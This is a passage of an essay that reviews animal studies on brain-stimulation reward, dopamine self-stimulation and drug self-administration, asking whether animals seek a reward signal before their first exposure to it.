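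The essay proposes an anatomical explanation, in which inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem contain rules such as "if the body is short of salt and salt is about to arrive, this is good". These circuits receive short-range predictions of bodily sensations, such as a salty taste, but little information about longer plans. On this account, one part of a thirsty rat's brain stores the information that the lever leads to the drink, and another part would treat the drink as especially good, but the two are not connected until the rat drinks while thirsty.

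This fits the flap and the watermelon well, but it is one person's theory, and its author admits that the experiments are hard to interpret. Salt may simply differ from sugar water, since animals can identify it by a particular taste and can die without it.

### Whether an inborn need could point at an electrode or a new drug

In the salt experiments, an inborn need for sodium acted through a taste the rats already knew. The taste appears to be essential, since *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* notes that disrupting either the bodily state or the sense of taste impairs the appetite for sodium. Even a rat badly short of sodium needs some way to recognise what would help.

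A rat can't taste or smell the current from an electrode, or a drug that enters a vein through a tube. So even if a rat were born needing more of the reward signal, it would have no inborn way to tell that a particular pedal would satisfy that need.

Something similar happens with nutrients that bypass the mouth. Burton and Balleine describe experiments in which researchers deprived rats of a nutrient, then gave them a new taste while delivering the nutrient directly to the stomach, the gut or the bloodstream. These rats became keener on the taste than rats that received the taste and the nutrient at separate times. The rats already needed the nutrient, but the taste became a guide to it only after they had experienced the two together. We would expect a drug to require at least as much learning, because it meets no need the animal was born with.

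A new drug could still come with a cue that animals find attractive from birth, such as the water or sugar it is dissolved in, or perhaps the smell of an intoxicating plant. A need could then lead the animal to its first dose, but only because the animal was seeking something other than the drug.

Repeating the salt experiment with an electrode would not settle the question either. The rats would first have to receive pulses in a state where they found them neutral or unpleasant. The experimenter would then change their bodily state and see whether they rushed to the pedal. A positive result would be remarkable, because it would mean that a need can make an artificial signal attractive before the animal has ever found it rewarding. But the rats would already have experienced the pulses, so the experiment could not show that they seek the signal before any contact with it.

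A hungry or thirsty rat might also step on an electrode's pedal more often than a contented one for reasons unrelated to the current. Similarly, in Dickinson and Nicholas's experiment, rats short of sodium pressed a lever more even when it had only ever given them plain water.

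## Electrode and light stimulation: before, during and after the first pulse

The rats in the salt experiments could recognise what they needed by its taste, but a rat with an electrode in its brain has no such cue. Electrodes do have an advantage over food and salt for studying first contact, because the experimenter knows when the animal received its first pulse and can compare its behaviour before and after.

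### The rat that kept returning to its corner

Olds began his work at McGill by studying a midbrain system that controls sleep. He first wanted to know whether stimulating it would attract a rat, repel it or do neither. In one rat, the electrode missed its target and landed in a nerve pathway from a part of the forebrain linked to smell.

Olds described the experiment in a 1956 article, which the National Academy of Sciences quotes in its memoir of him. He put the rat in a large box and gave it a mild shock through the electrode whenever it went to one corner. The rat kept coming back. After several visits it went somewhere else and fell asleep, but the next day it seemed even more interested in the corner.

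At first Olds assumed the current made the rat curious. He then found he could steer the rat to almost any spot in the box by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction. Drawing it to a different corner took about five minutes. He later made the rat hungry and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms and a shock halfway down the right one. The rat learned to go to the halfway point, and it always stopped there without going on to the food.

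*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions of rat brain* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the discovery. Olds delivered the first pulse himself, so we cannot infer from it what the rat wanted beforehand.

### Alone with a live pedal

Olds soon let the rats control the current. In the set-up he describes in his 1958 review, the current came on only when the rat stepped on a pedal, and each step produced at most half a second of it. The experimenter gave no pulses, so the rat triggered its own first pulse.

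Rats looking out of the box stepped on a pedal that delivered no pulses about 25 times in their first hour. A rat with a working pedal would therefore usually get its first pulse by accident within minutes, whether it wanted one or not. After the first hour, rats stepped on the non-working pedal only about five times an hour or less, which looks like ordinary curiosity wearing off.

When the electrode was in one of the best places, the rat responded to the first pulse at once. It sniffed in every corner of the box and quickly handled whatever lay in its path until it stepped on the pedal again. It stopped wandering after its second or third press, and within a minute or two of the first pulse it was pressing once or twice a second.

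How fast a rat kept pressing the pedal depended on where the electrode was. Rats pressed about 200 times an hour when it was at the front of the forebrain, often around 5,000 times at the back of the hypothalamus, and up to 7,000 times in part of the midbrain. Olds also raised the current in small steps. With no current, the rats pressed between 4 and 40 times an hour, and the rate rose rapidly once the current passed a threshold, usually 20 or 30 microamperes. The box and the pedal were the same throughout, so the current must have caused the differences in rate.

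When the rat searched after the first pulse, it was already eager but did not yet know that the pedal mattered. The current may simply cause searching, so the search need not be a sign that the rat had wanted such a signal all along and recognised it when it came. *External Stimulus Control of Self-Stimulation Behavior* (Sadowski, 1980) describes how Sadowski chose electrodes in dogs. He stimulated each dog's brain through one electrode after another and watched for signs of a rewarding site. These signs included sniffing and exploring the surroundings, even though the dogs had nothing to look for at that point.

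*The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022) discusses a theory that would explain this. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp proposed that the medial forebrain bundle, a large tract of nerve fibres where stimulation produces especially vigorous pressing, is the core of a system for investigating and eagerly approaching things. If he was right, a pulse there would make a rat search even if the rat did not know what it was searching for.

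A rat also could not know whether its first pulse would be pleasant. In an early experiment, Olds implanted 76 electrodes more or less at random in the middle and front of rats' brains. Rats worked for current at 36 of these points (47%), avoided it at 11 (14%), and did neither at the other 29. Even rats with electrodes in the unpleasant places pressed the pedal two or three times before stopping.

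### Light in place of current

An electric current excites whatever cells are near the electrode tip, and in Olds's rats it reached cells at least half a millimetre away. According to Pallikaras and Shizgal, brief pulses in the medial forebrain bundle mostly excite thick, insulated fibres that do not belong to dopamine neurons, because the thin fibres of dopamine neurons respond less readily to current. The usual explanation has been that the insulated fibres pass the excitation on to the dopamine neurons, but Pallikaras and Shizgal think recent results fit better with two separate routes that join further on. Under either explanation, a rat pressing for current does not give clear evidence about dopamine.

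Researchers can now activate dopamine neurons without directly activating other types of neuron. They inject a virus carrying the gene for a light-sensitive protein into the brains of genetically modified mice, in which only the dopamine neurons produce the protein. Flashes of blue light through an implanted optical fibre then make those neurons fire.

In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) used this method to test whether mice would learn to press a lever when the only reward was activity in their own dopamine neurons. The mice were neither hungry nor thirsty and had not been used in earlier experiments. Eight had the light-sensitive protein, while four control mice had only a fluorescent protein that does not make neurons fire in response to light. Each cage had an active lever, which triggered five seconds of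 rapid flashes, and an inactive lever, which produced no light.

Over ten daily sessions, the mice with the light-sensitive protein pressed the active lever far more than the control mice did, and all eight preferred it to the inactive one. When Rossi and colleagues switched which lever was active for three of the mice, those mice changed levers to follow it. The control mice had the same surgery, laser and moving levers, so these can't explain why the other mice pressed more.

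However, the control group doesn't show why any mouse pressed the lever the first time. Rossi and colleagues don't describe any sessions without light that would show how often the mice pressed before they first received it. The gap between the two groups also did not widen significantly over the ten sessions, so the mice may have done much of their learning on the first day.

Ilango, Kesner and colleagues (2014) did include such sessions in *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons potentiates the initiation of conditioned approach behavior*. They put eight inexperienced mice in a chamber with two levers for 30 minutes at a time. In the first two sessions, pressing the active lever lit a small lamp for a second but did not trigger the laser. The mice pressed both levers fairly rarely, and pressed the active one no more in the second session than in the first.

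In the third session, each press on the active lever also produced about half a second of laser flashes. The mice pressed significantly more in that session than in the one before, and the rate kept rising until about the fifth session. By the seventh, they were typically pressing almost nonstop, and one mouse averaged 243 presses every five minutes. The mice pressed the inactive lever no more than they had at the start.

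These mice had no drug, food or free pulse to start them pressing, and the inactive lever was a good control for presses made by accident or out of curiosity. But in the first two sessions the active lever could not deliver the signal, and nothing indicated to them that it later would, so their low rate of pressing is not evidence that they didn't want the signal.

Rossi and colleagues mention a less successful experiment of this kind, in which light could only revive nose-poking that mice had earlier learned and then given up.

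We also don't know what the mice were pursuing once they had learned to press. Rossi and colleagues let four mice keep the light on by holding the lever down. If the light had been immediately pleasant, we would expect the mice to learn to hold the lever longer. Over six sessions they held it for less and less time, but pressed it as often as before. Rossi and colleagues conclude that the stimulation was not an immediate pleasure that the mice wanted to prolong, though they can't rule out a delayed pleasure or one that comes when the dopamine activity suddenly drops.

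### Working for pulses through foot shocks

Once an animal knows where to get the stimulation, it will often put up with pain for it. Olds built a box with a lever at each end and an electrified grid in between. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, and then had to cross the grid to get three more pulses at the other. Olds increased the shock until the rat stopped crossing. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal.

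Not all animals are this persistent. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), mice spent about two weeks learning to poke their noses into a hole for bursts of light that activated their dopamine neurons. For the next three days, every third burst came with a half-second shock to the feet. Of 38 mice, 19 kept going and 19 soon cut back. In later groups, 6 of 20 and 12 of 24 persisted. A statistical procedure sorted the mice into these two types, and such procedures can divide almost any set of animals in two, so the exact shares may not mean much. Still, many of the mice clearly gave up much of the stimulation when it came with a fairly mild shock, even after two weeks of regular access.

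### Whether an experienced animal needs a fresh pulse

The first rat that Olds tested with a lever pressed it about once every five seconds. After half an hour he switched off the current. The rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. When Olds turned the current back on and gave the rat one free shock, it started pressing again.

Ilango and colleagues saw much the same with light. Their mice pressed more than 200 times in five minutes while the laser was on. Five minutes after it went off, they were pressing fewer than 50 times per five minutes. Five free bursts of light, one per second, brought the mice back to nearly their original rate.

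Animals that have worked for food usually take longer to give up when the food stops. If even experienced animals want stimulation only just after a pulse, it is hard to see how an animal that has never had one could want it. The need for free pulses is therefore relevant to whether animals want stimulation before their first pulse, although all the animals in these experiments had received theirs long before.

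In 1963 the psychologists J. A. Deutsch and C. I. Howarth proposed an explanation that Sadowski calls the drive-decay theory. They suggested that each pulse reinforces the press just before it and also creates a drive to press again, which briefly outlasts the pulse. The next press produces another pulse, which renews the drive. If something interrupts this cycle, the drive fades and the animal stops pressing. A hungry rat is different because its hunger lasts until it eats.

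In most experiments, an animal that stops getting stimulation goes on to make unrewarded presses, so it could stop because it has learned that pressing no longer works. Howarth and Deutsch instead kept rats away from the lever for a few seconds. The rats made no unrewarded presses in that time, but they still failed to resume pressing. The time since the last pulse seemed to matter more than the number of unrewarded presses.

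Deutsch, D. W. Adams and R. J. Metzner then had thirsty rats choose between brain stimulation and water in a T-shaped maze. The rats chose stimulation if they had received pulses shortly before, but chose water after a long delay.

The theory explains this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thirst pulls a rat towards water with a strength of 2, and that a series of pulses leaves a pull of 16 towards stimulation, which halves every minute. After one minute the pull of stimulation is 8, and the rat chooses stimulation. After three minutes it is 2, the same as the pull of water, and from then on the rat chooses water. A rat twice as thirsty would switch after two minutes.

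Charles Gallistel, another psychologist, was among the first to study priming with brain stimulation. A useful tool is a runway with a lever at the far end. The experimenter can give the rat free pulses before it sets off, and can separately change the number or strength of the pulses it earns at the lever. *Runway performance of rats for brain-stimulation or food reward* (1975) describes two such experiments, with eight rats in total. The rats' speed jumped to a new level when the experimenters changed the free pulses, but shifted gradually when they changed the pulses at the lever, as one would expect if the rats were learning how good the reward now was. Free pulses also made rats slower when they ran for food, so the pulses did not simply make them more energetic.

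Free pulses therefore affect how much a rat wants stimulation at that moment. Food can have a similar priming effect. In *Effects of food primes on the operant behavior of nondeprived rats*, Eiserer (1978) tested four rats that had learned to press a lever for food pellets and now had all the food they wanted. Whenever a rat had not pressed for two minutes, he gave it a free pellet, played the click of the pellet dispenser, or did nothing. The rats pressed within the next minute 44% of the time after a free pellet, compared with 16% after the click and 16% after nothing. Eiserer compares this to salted nuts, which are easy to leave alone until one has eaten a mouthful.

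This suggests another ordinary explanation for why a rat searches after its first pulse. If a surprise pellet makes a well-fed rat look for more pellets, a surprise pulse might make a rat look for more of whatever it has just received, even if it wanted none a minute earlier. Eiserer's rats had likewise mostly been grooming, resting or wandering about before the free pellet arrived. The comparison is imperfect because his rats already knew where pellets came from. Eiserer thinks a free pellet could not have made them press the lever unless they had already associated pressing with food.

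### Animals that start without one

Sadowski reports that animals need a free pulse at the start of a session early in training, but that later many go to the lever as soon as the experimenter puts them in the box. The drive-decay theory alone can't explain this change, because it predicts that animals would need a free pulse at the start of every session. The behavior is especially clear in dogs. Some pressed the lever before anyone had connected them to the stimulator, and others pressed many times without getting any current. Unlike Howarth and Deutsch's rats, some dogs also came straight back to the lever after the experimenters had kept them from it for a minute or more.

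Sadowski trained dogs to press a lever for brain stimulation when they heard a tone. He then turned off the current for four of them but kept playing the tone. These dogs stopped pressing within one session, but at the next session they started again when they heard the tone. They stopped for good only after several sessions without current. A drive left over from the last pulse would have died away long before then.

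*Successive sensory discriminative behavior maintained by intracranial self-stimulation reinforcement* describes other animals, which learned that a noise and a light together meant that stimulation was available. The gap between one such signal and the next ranged from 7.5 seconds to 30 minutes, and the animals responded as quickly after long gaps as after short ones.

Ilango and colleagues also varied priming in their light experiment, giving the mice five free bursts before each new laser setting in some sessions and none in others. The mice pressed at similar rates in both kinds of session. However, the researchers ran the settings in opposite orders in the two kinds, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of priming.

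Animals do not always lose interest quickly when the current stops. Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, note that squirrel monkeys do not readily stop pressing unless the bar is at the limit of their reach. An animal may therefore give up much sooner when a press takes effort than when it takes almost none.

The best-known evidence against the need for a fresh pulse comes from a maze experiment. Olds wondered whether his rats sought the current or just pressed compulsively when they were in a small box, so he trained eight rats to run through a maze to a pedal that delivered stimulation and seven others to run through it for food. The rats running for stimulation learned almost as quickly as those running for food, and by the end they ran as fast.

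The first run of each day is what matters here, because the rats had received no stimulation since the day before. On average, it took the stimulation group:

- over 100 seconds on the first day
- about 50 seconds on the second
- 30 seconds on the third
- 12 seconds on the fourth.

Olds concluded that a rat will run directly to the stimulation without first getting a sample to arouse its desire. But on the first day, the rats could not have known that the maze led to a pedal that delivered stimulation.

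These rats had gone 24 hours without food, which complicates the result. The runway experiments found that hunger makes rats run faster for stimulation even though they get nothing to eat. Thirst has a smaller effect. When the experimenters withheld food, the change was sudden, as it was after free pulses, rather than gradual, as in learning. So hunger could have had the same effect as a free pulse in Olds's maze, and well-fed rats might have been much slower to set off.

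But hunger cannot easily explain why the rats ran faster from one day to the next if they were about equally hungry each day. Knowing the maze does not seem to be enough to explain it either. In the 1929 experiment, the rats that learned the layout of a maze without any food caught up with the others only once food appeared. Olds's rats had apparently learned that there was something worth running for. Comparisons with equally hungry rats running to a pedal that gave no stimulation, and with rats running for food, would have been useful.

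The drive-decay theory and the evidence against it can probably be reconciled. Sadowski favours the view that the box, the lever and the tone come to attract an animal because it has learned to associate them with stimulation. This would give an experienced animal a lasting reason to start, and a fresh pulse could temporarily make that reason much stronger. It would also explain why Olds's rats ran to the pedal after a night without stimulation, while Deutsch's thirsty rats turned to water after a delay. Olds's rats had no competing reward at the end of the maze, so even a moderate attraction to the pedal was enough to get them moving.

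### What the first pulse can and cannot reveal

In all these experiments, the animals begin to clearly pursue the stimulation only after they first receive it, often within minutes. The change is easiest to see in the mice that had two sessions with non-working levers before the laser was turned on. From this evidence alone, we might well conclude that the first pulse creates the motive.

But from the first pulse, the animal also learns that stimulation exists and, after a press or two, where to get it. A rat that had always wanted a stronger signal would therefore have started pressing just as quickly. The same problem arises with the observation that animals tend to need free pulses early in training but not later. The early pulses may build up a motive, but when Sadowski first trained his dogs, he gave them current for any movement towards the lever, which must also have helped them find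 out what the lever did.

Olds's live pedal comes close to the fair test described at the start, and the dead pedal is a good control, but the rats were given no clue that the live pedal would deliver current. The only relevant observation from each rat is how long it took to first step on the pedal. Without a clue, there is no reason for this time to differ between a rat that wanted the current and one that didn't.

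The rats with a dead pedal largely ignored it after the first hour. This is perhaps slight evidence that they were not looking for anything in particular, since a rat with a strong desire for the signal might have kept trying everything in the box. But a rat that had been looking for a reward signal would also have had good reason to lose interest in a pedal after stepping on it 25 times and getting nothing.

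## Drug experiments: what animals do when a drug is first offered

An experimenter can offer a drug, through a lever or in a bottle, to an animal that has never had it and see what the animal does. Rats left alone with Olds's live pedal were in a similar position. But drug researchers have tested many different drugs, including some that the animals turned out to dislike, and counted how many animals took up each one. They can also fill the drug pump with salt water to measure how often an animal presses the lever when pressing delivers no drug.

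The earliest drug experiments don't have these advantages, because the experimenters made the animals dependent on morphine before offering them a choice.

### Animals that were already dependent

In *Morphine addiction in chimpanzees*, Spragg (1940) describes training four unrestrained chimpanzees to come to him and accept injections of salt water, using fruit, praise and pats as rewards. Once they were dependent on morphine, he let them choose between fruit and an injection of the drug. According to Banks and Negus (2012), in *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration*, their choice depended largely on whether they were in withdrawal, the illness that sets in when a dependent animal goes without the drug. Withdrawal made them more likely to choose morphine. The earlier training could explain why they approached a syringe at all, but not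 why they were more likely to choose the injection during withdrawal.

The pharmacologist Maurice Seevers accepted this result and thought he had seen something similar in rhesus monkeys. But in *Animal Experimentation in Studying Addiction to the Newer Synthetic Analgesics* (1948), he also wrote that nobody had seen any animal show the kind of pleasure that human addicts get from such drugs. Monkeys given the synthetic opioids methadone and meperidine for fairly long periods showed no desire for them. However, the researchers decided when to give each dose, so the monkeys had little opportunity to show desire. Twenty years later, Seevers and two colleagues gave monkeys a lever to dose themselves, and most of them took morphine.

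In 1962, James Weeks developed a method that let rats inject themselves with morphine through a tube in a vein by pressing a lever, but he first made the rats dependent with automatic injections. In a follow-up, *Factors affecting voluntary morphine intake in self-maintained addicted rats* (1964), Weeks and Collins gradually reduced the amount of morphine per press. The rats pressed more often, though not enough to keep their total intake the same.

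*Inducing a Preference for Morphine in Rats without Premedication* (Kumar, Steinberg and Stolerman, 1968) explains why researchers usually made animals dependent on morphine. They gave an animal growing doses every day for two or three weeks and then stopped. Only more morphine would relieve the withdrawal, so the animal learned to seek it. Monkeys could learn to press for morphine without this treatment, but much more slowly, and most researchers considered the treatment essential for rats.

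A rat dependent on morphine, like a rat short of sodium, has a bodily need that one particular substance will relieve. But morphine itself creates the need, so the rat has already had many doses by the time it feels that need. We therefore cannot tell from its lever pressing what it wanted before the first dose.

### Monkeys with no drug history

In *Self-Administration of Psychoactive Substances by the Monkey*, Deneau, Yanagita and Seevers (1969) offered drugs to monkeys that had never had them. Each monkey lived in a cubicle with two levers on the wall and wore a harness that carried a thin tube to a vein near its heart. One lever made a pump inject the monkey. The other ran the same pump with the same sounds but sent the liquid back into the bottle, so a monkey that only enjoyed setting off the pump had no reason to prefer either lever.

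For the first few days, the working lever injected only salt water. The monkeys pressed it anyway, which Deneau and colleagues attributed to natural curiosity. Once the researchers knew how often each monkey pressed, they replaced the salt water with a drug and put a coloured lens over the light above the levers. The monkey's next press on the working lever delivered its first dose. If a monkey had stopped pressing by then, the researchers taped a raisin or a small piece of candy to the lever, and the monkey set off the injection pump while trying to get it.

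If the monkey did not start pressing the lever for the drug, a timer triggered injections at regular intervals, usually for about a month. The lever still worked during this time, so the monkey could give itself extra doses. The table shows how many monkeys started pressing for each drug before and after these timed injections.

| Drug | Started without free doses | Started after free doses |
|---|---|---|
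| Morphine (2.5 mg/kg) | 7 of 10 | the other 3 |
| Codeine | 4 of 5 | the fifth |
| Cocaine (0.25 mg/kg) | 2 of 4 | not tried |
| Cocaine (1 mg/kg) | 3, including 2 that had ignored the smaller dose | not needed |
| Amphetamine | 5 | not needed |
| Pentobarbital, a sedative | 5 | not needed |
| Alcohol, injected | 4 of 5 | the fifth still refused |
| Caffeine (5 mg/kg) | 1 of 4 | 2 more |
| Mescaline, a hallucinogen | 0 of 4 | 0 |
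| Nalorphine, which blocks many effects of morphine | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| Chlorpromazine, an antipsychotic | 0 of 6 | 2 of 3, for a few weeks |

No monkey took up salt water, even when the researchers used raisins.

The monkeys settled into regular use at very different speeds. Within a week, those on pentobarbital were taking as much as they physically could, struggling to reach the lever as soon as they had recovered enough from the previous dose. Those on morphine increased their intake for six or seven weeks before it levelled off. Cocaine use rose quickly but erratically, and with unlimited access it ended in convulsions and death within 30 days. At high doses of cocaine and amphetamine, the monkeys also pressed the dummy lever as often as the working one, so the number of presses was no longer a good guide to what they wanted.

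Monkeys could learn to avoid a drug even faster. After a single dose of nalorphine, they would not press the lever even to get a raisin. Four other monkeys that had readily taken morphine refused a mixture of morphine and nalorphine, so they were not just pressing out of habit.

Deneau and colleagues describe no difference in how the monkeys came to take their first doses of drugs they would later pursue and drugs they would later refuse. Their responses differed only after a drug had reached the brain. If the monkeys could tell in advance that cocaine was worth having, they might have needed fewer raisins to start taking it than to start taking nalorphine, but the researchers don't report how often they used raisins for each drug.

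### Why animals take some drugs and refuse others

Cannabis is another drug that animals are slow to take up. *Cannabinoid Regulation of Brain Reward Processing* describes an experiment in which monkeys with no drug history did not inject themselves with THC, the main active ingredient in cannabis. The review also reports that two of six monkeys injected themselves with THC after forced injections had made them dependent and they had gone through withdrawal. Another monkey took THC after a period of injecting itself with cocaine.

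Experiments on brain stimulation may help explain the difference between cocaine and THC. *Optical Intracranial Self-Stimulation (oICSS)* (Song, Soler-Cedeño and Xi, 2024) reviews studies in which animals pressed a lever for pulses of brain stimulation at various frequencies. After a dose of cocaine, rats worked for pulses at lower frequencies than before, as if each pulse had become more rewarding. High doses of THC had the opposite effect, while low doses acted like cocaine in some studies but not in others. Cocaine also made mice more eager for flashes of light that activated their dopamine neurons, and THC made them less eager.

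The match is imperfect, because morphine, which monkeys take readily, also weakened the effect of the pulses at first when the dose was high and strengthened it only later. Still, the match suggests that whether animals take up a drug depends largely on how it affects the reward system after they receive it.

An animal may also take a drug without settling into regular use. *Transient reinforcing effects of phenylisopropylamine and indolealkylamine hallucinogens in rhesus monkeys* reports a 2004 experiment in which three of four monkeys pressed rapidly for the hallucinogens mescaline, psilocybin or DMT in at least one session, but did not keep it up. The study suggests that these drugs may be weakly rewarding, or rewarding and unpleasant at once. Deneau and colleagues might have missed such brief use because they were looking for steady use.

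### What free doses change

The three monkeys that had ignored the larger dose of morphine began injecting themselves soon after the timer started giving them a dose every four hours. They eventually took as much per day as the other seven. This could be because they had become dependent and learned that pressing the lever relieved their withdrawal.

But the monkeys given caffeine showed no visible effects while taking it and no withdrawal symptoms when it stopped, and free doses still led some of them to start pressing for it. So repeated exposure can apparently make a drug attractive without causing withdrawal. Like Balleine's hungry rats, a monkey may need to experience the reward in a particular bodily state, or simply several times, before it will press for it.

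A free pulse of brain stimulation mainly revives an animal's interest for a few minutes, whereas these monkeys kept taking morphine for weeks. Free doses do not always lead an animal to take a drug, since one monkey still refused alcohol after four weeks of hourly injections. A summary of Nichols (1965), in *How Opiates Change Behavior*, reports that rats that gave themselves morphine became addicted, while rats that received it passively did not. We would expect this, because a rat that is given an injection has done nothing that the drug could strengthen.

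Animals often showed no interest in a drug after the first dose, but later took it in large amounts. They therefore probably had not been looking for the drug before they were given it. However, the first dose may have been too small to notice, or its unpleasant effects may have hidden the rewarding ones.

### How a laboratory animal comes to press the first time

Many researchers don't wait for an animal to find the drug by chance. In *Longitudinal and Concurrent Changes in Brain and Gut due to Morphine Self-Administration* (2025), for example, researchers first taught rats to press levers for sugar pellets in half-hour sessions over two days, with a different lever working each day. On the third day, one of the levers began to deliver morphine instead, and the rats had access to it for two hours a day over 14 sessions.

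A rat that presses a lever on the third day is most likely looking for sugar, because it was trained with sugar on both levers. It gets morphine instead, and by the next session we can no longer separate its interest in the drug from its experience with the drug. The training explains why the rat pressed at all, but it cannot explain a later preference for the morphine lever, since it gave the rat equal reason to try each one.

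Researchers can also get animals to start taking a drug by keeping them hungry. In the THC review, rats took more THC than placebo when researchers kept them at 80% of their normal weight. As with the rats that were short of sodium, the need alone may have made them press more.

Other researchers test animals that have never been in an experiment. Bozarth, Murray and Wise (1989) tested such rats with heroin in one experiment and cocaine in another (*Influence of housing conditions on the acquisition of intravenous heroin and cocaine*). These rats have no dependence to relieve, but they do explore their cages, so their first presses may come only from curiosity.

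### Differences between individuals

In *Metabolomics analysis of serum in a rat heroin self-administration model*, 12 rats could poke their noses into a hole to get heroin. Five did not take enough to meet the criteria for self-administration, and the researchers excluded them. The published graph of rising heroin use therefore covers only the other seven. Excluding the five makes sense in a study of heroin's effects on the blood, but readers could easily think that every rat offered heroin wants it.

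Small experiments can also be hard to interpret. In *Varied behavioral responses induced by morphine in the tree shrew*, three tree shrews had access to morphine for 12 days. On average they pressed the lever that delivered morphine more than the other one, but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

In 1989 Pier Vincenzo Piazza and his colleagues offered rats low doses of amphetamine, and only some learned to inject themselves. Rats that had moved about more in an unfamiliar place before the test took more of the drug during the first days.

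A rat that moves about more will probably also bump into a lever more often and get its first dose sooner, so these results don't show that the rats took amphetamine because they were looking for excitement. The more active rats may also have been more sensitive to the drug. Piazza, Deroche-Gamonent and colleagues (2000) later pointed out in *Vertical Shifts in Self-Administration Dose–Response Functions Predict a Drug-Vulnerable Phenotype* that earlier research had compared animals that differed in their sensitivity to low doses. This matters because an animal that seems uninterested in a drug may just need a larger dose, as with the two monkeys that ignored a small dose of cocaine but took one four times as large.

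### Why alcohol is easier to inject than to drink

Four of Deneau's five monkeys injected themselves with alcohol, but persuading animals to drink it has proved much harder. *Making Animals Alcoholic*, a history of this research, describes how Nancy Mello and Jack Mendelson rewarded rats with milk for drinking a 10% alcohol solution. The rats drank some but did not become tolerant or dependent. Rewarding monkeys with banana pellets also failed to get them drunk. Mello and Mendelson then let monkeys avoid an electric shock by choosing alcohol, but the monkeys learned to fake licking it.

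The burning taste of strong alcohol is one obstacle, because an animal has to drink it before feeling any effect. Alcohol also has to pass through the gut before it reaches the brain, and this delay makes it harder for the animal to connect the effect with drinking. An injection avoids the taste and most of the delay.

Researchers often get rats to drink alcohol by mixing it into sweetened water. A rat drinks the mixture for its sweetness and feels the alcohol later. The researchers can then add more alcohol and gradually take away the sugar.

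Researchers use other methods with monkeys. In *Concurrent nonindependent fixed-ratio schedules of alcohol self-administration*, they raised the alcohol concentration of one monkey's drink from 2% to 16% in six steps. *Cross-species epigenetic regulation of nucleus accumbens KCNN3 transcripts by excessive ethanol drinking* covers 49 macaques that had started on alcohol through a feeding schedule that makes animals drink far more than they need. The monkeys then had free access to water and 4% alcohol for 22 hours a day for more than a year. The amount they drank varied enough that the researchers sorted them into four categories.

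Morphine causes the same difficulty because it is bitter. Kumar and colleagues note that even dependent rats at first chose water over a morphine solution, although the morphine would have relieved their withdrawal. So an animal can refuse a drink even when the drug in it would help. It can also accept a drink for reasons unrelated to the drug, and this problem also affects reports of wild animals eating fermenting fruit.

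### Cocaine or sweet water

Most of these animals had little to do except press for a drug. Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, gave rats an alternative. The rats had never had cocaine, refined sugar or artificial sweetener. One lever gave them an injection of cocaine, and the other gave them 20 seconds with water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day a rat could first try each lever twice. It then chose one of the two rewards eight times, with ten minutes between choices.

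Of the rats offered both cocaine and sweet water, 94% preferred the sweet water. The preference was statistically reliable by the second day. Thirst didn't explain it, because rats offered cocaine or plain water chose cocaine.

Even rats with a long history of cocaine use came to prefer sweet water. Eleven rats had access to cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks, and their daily intake more than tripled. When they could then choose between cocaine and sweet water, they quickly shifted to the water, and after ten days none of them still preferred cocaine.

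Banks and Negus report that monkeys almost always choose the larger of two cocaine doses, and that they choose a dose less often if it comes after a delay. Lenoir and colleagues tested whether the rats preferred sweet water because the cocaine dose was too small or arrived too late. They raised the dose from 0.25 to 1.5 mg, half the amount that causes convulsions, and the rats still preferred sweet water. Cocaine took about six seconds to act, so in another test they delayed the sweet water by up to 18 seconds. The rats chose it slightly less often but still preferred it.

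A more serious objection is that rats will often work harder for cocaine than for something sweet. *Sugar addiction*, a 2016 review, concludes that rodents' motivation for sugar appears less robust than their motivation for cocaine or heroin. Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010) found this too in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, when they required three more presses for each reward than for the last. Before giving up, their 29 rats made about twice as many presses for a single reward of cocaine as for one of sweet water. When the same rats could choose between the two, however, 24 preferred sweet water.

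Cantin and colleagues suspected that the rats worked so hard for cocaine partly because the drug is a stimulant, which builds up in the body when doses come close together. When they made another 23 rats wait ten minutes after each reward, the most times the rats would press for a dose of cocaine fell to about the same number as for sweet water. They also let 12 experienced rats press both levers when neither delivered anything, and these rats pressed the sweet-water lever more. This is good evidence that rats can work hard for a drug without preferring it.

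The preference for sweet water depends on how many lever presses it takes to get it. Rats chose the two rewards equally often when sweet water required about eight times as many presses as cocaine. When it required 16 times as many, nearly all of them chose cocaine. When both required the same number of presses, rats valued a very weak saccharin solution about as much as cocaine. A minority preferred cocaine, including just under 15% of the rats with the heaviest past use.

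These results may not apply to other animals or rewards. In one example from Banks and Negus, animals choosing between cocaine and food chose cocaine more often as the dose increased, unlike Lenoir's rats. Most of the studies Banks and Negus review used monkeys.

Cocaine causes an unusually large release of dopamine, and Cantin and colleagues note that this release does not fade with repeated use. A rat that always chose whatever released the most dopamine should therefore have chosen cocaine. The result counts against the idea that rats want as much dopamine as possible. It does not show that they prefer natural rewards to the reward signal, because dopamine levels that stay high for minutes are different from brief bursts, and sweet water may have produced the stronger reward signal.

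### Whether any animal sought a drug before its first dose

Lenoir and colleagues also tested 30 rats with cocaine on one lever and nothing on the other. On the first day, these rats showed no preference between the levers, and neither did the rats that could get only saccharin or those that could get both cocaine and saccharin.

This is not direct evidence that rats don't want cocaine before they have had it. The rats could sample each lever twice before making their choices, so many of them had probably already received cocaine. They also had no way of knowing which lever delivered it before trying the levers.

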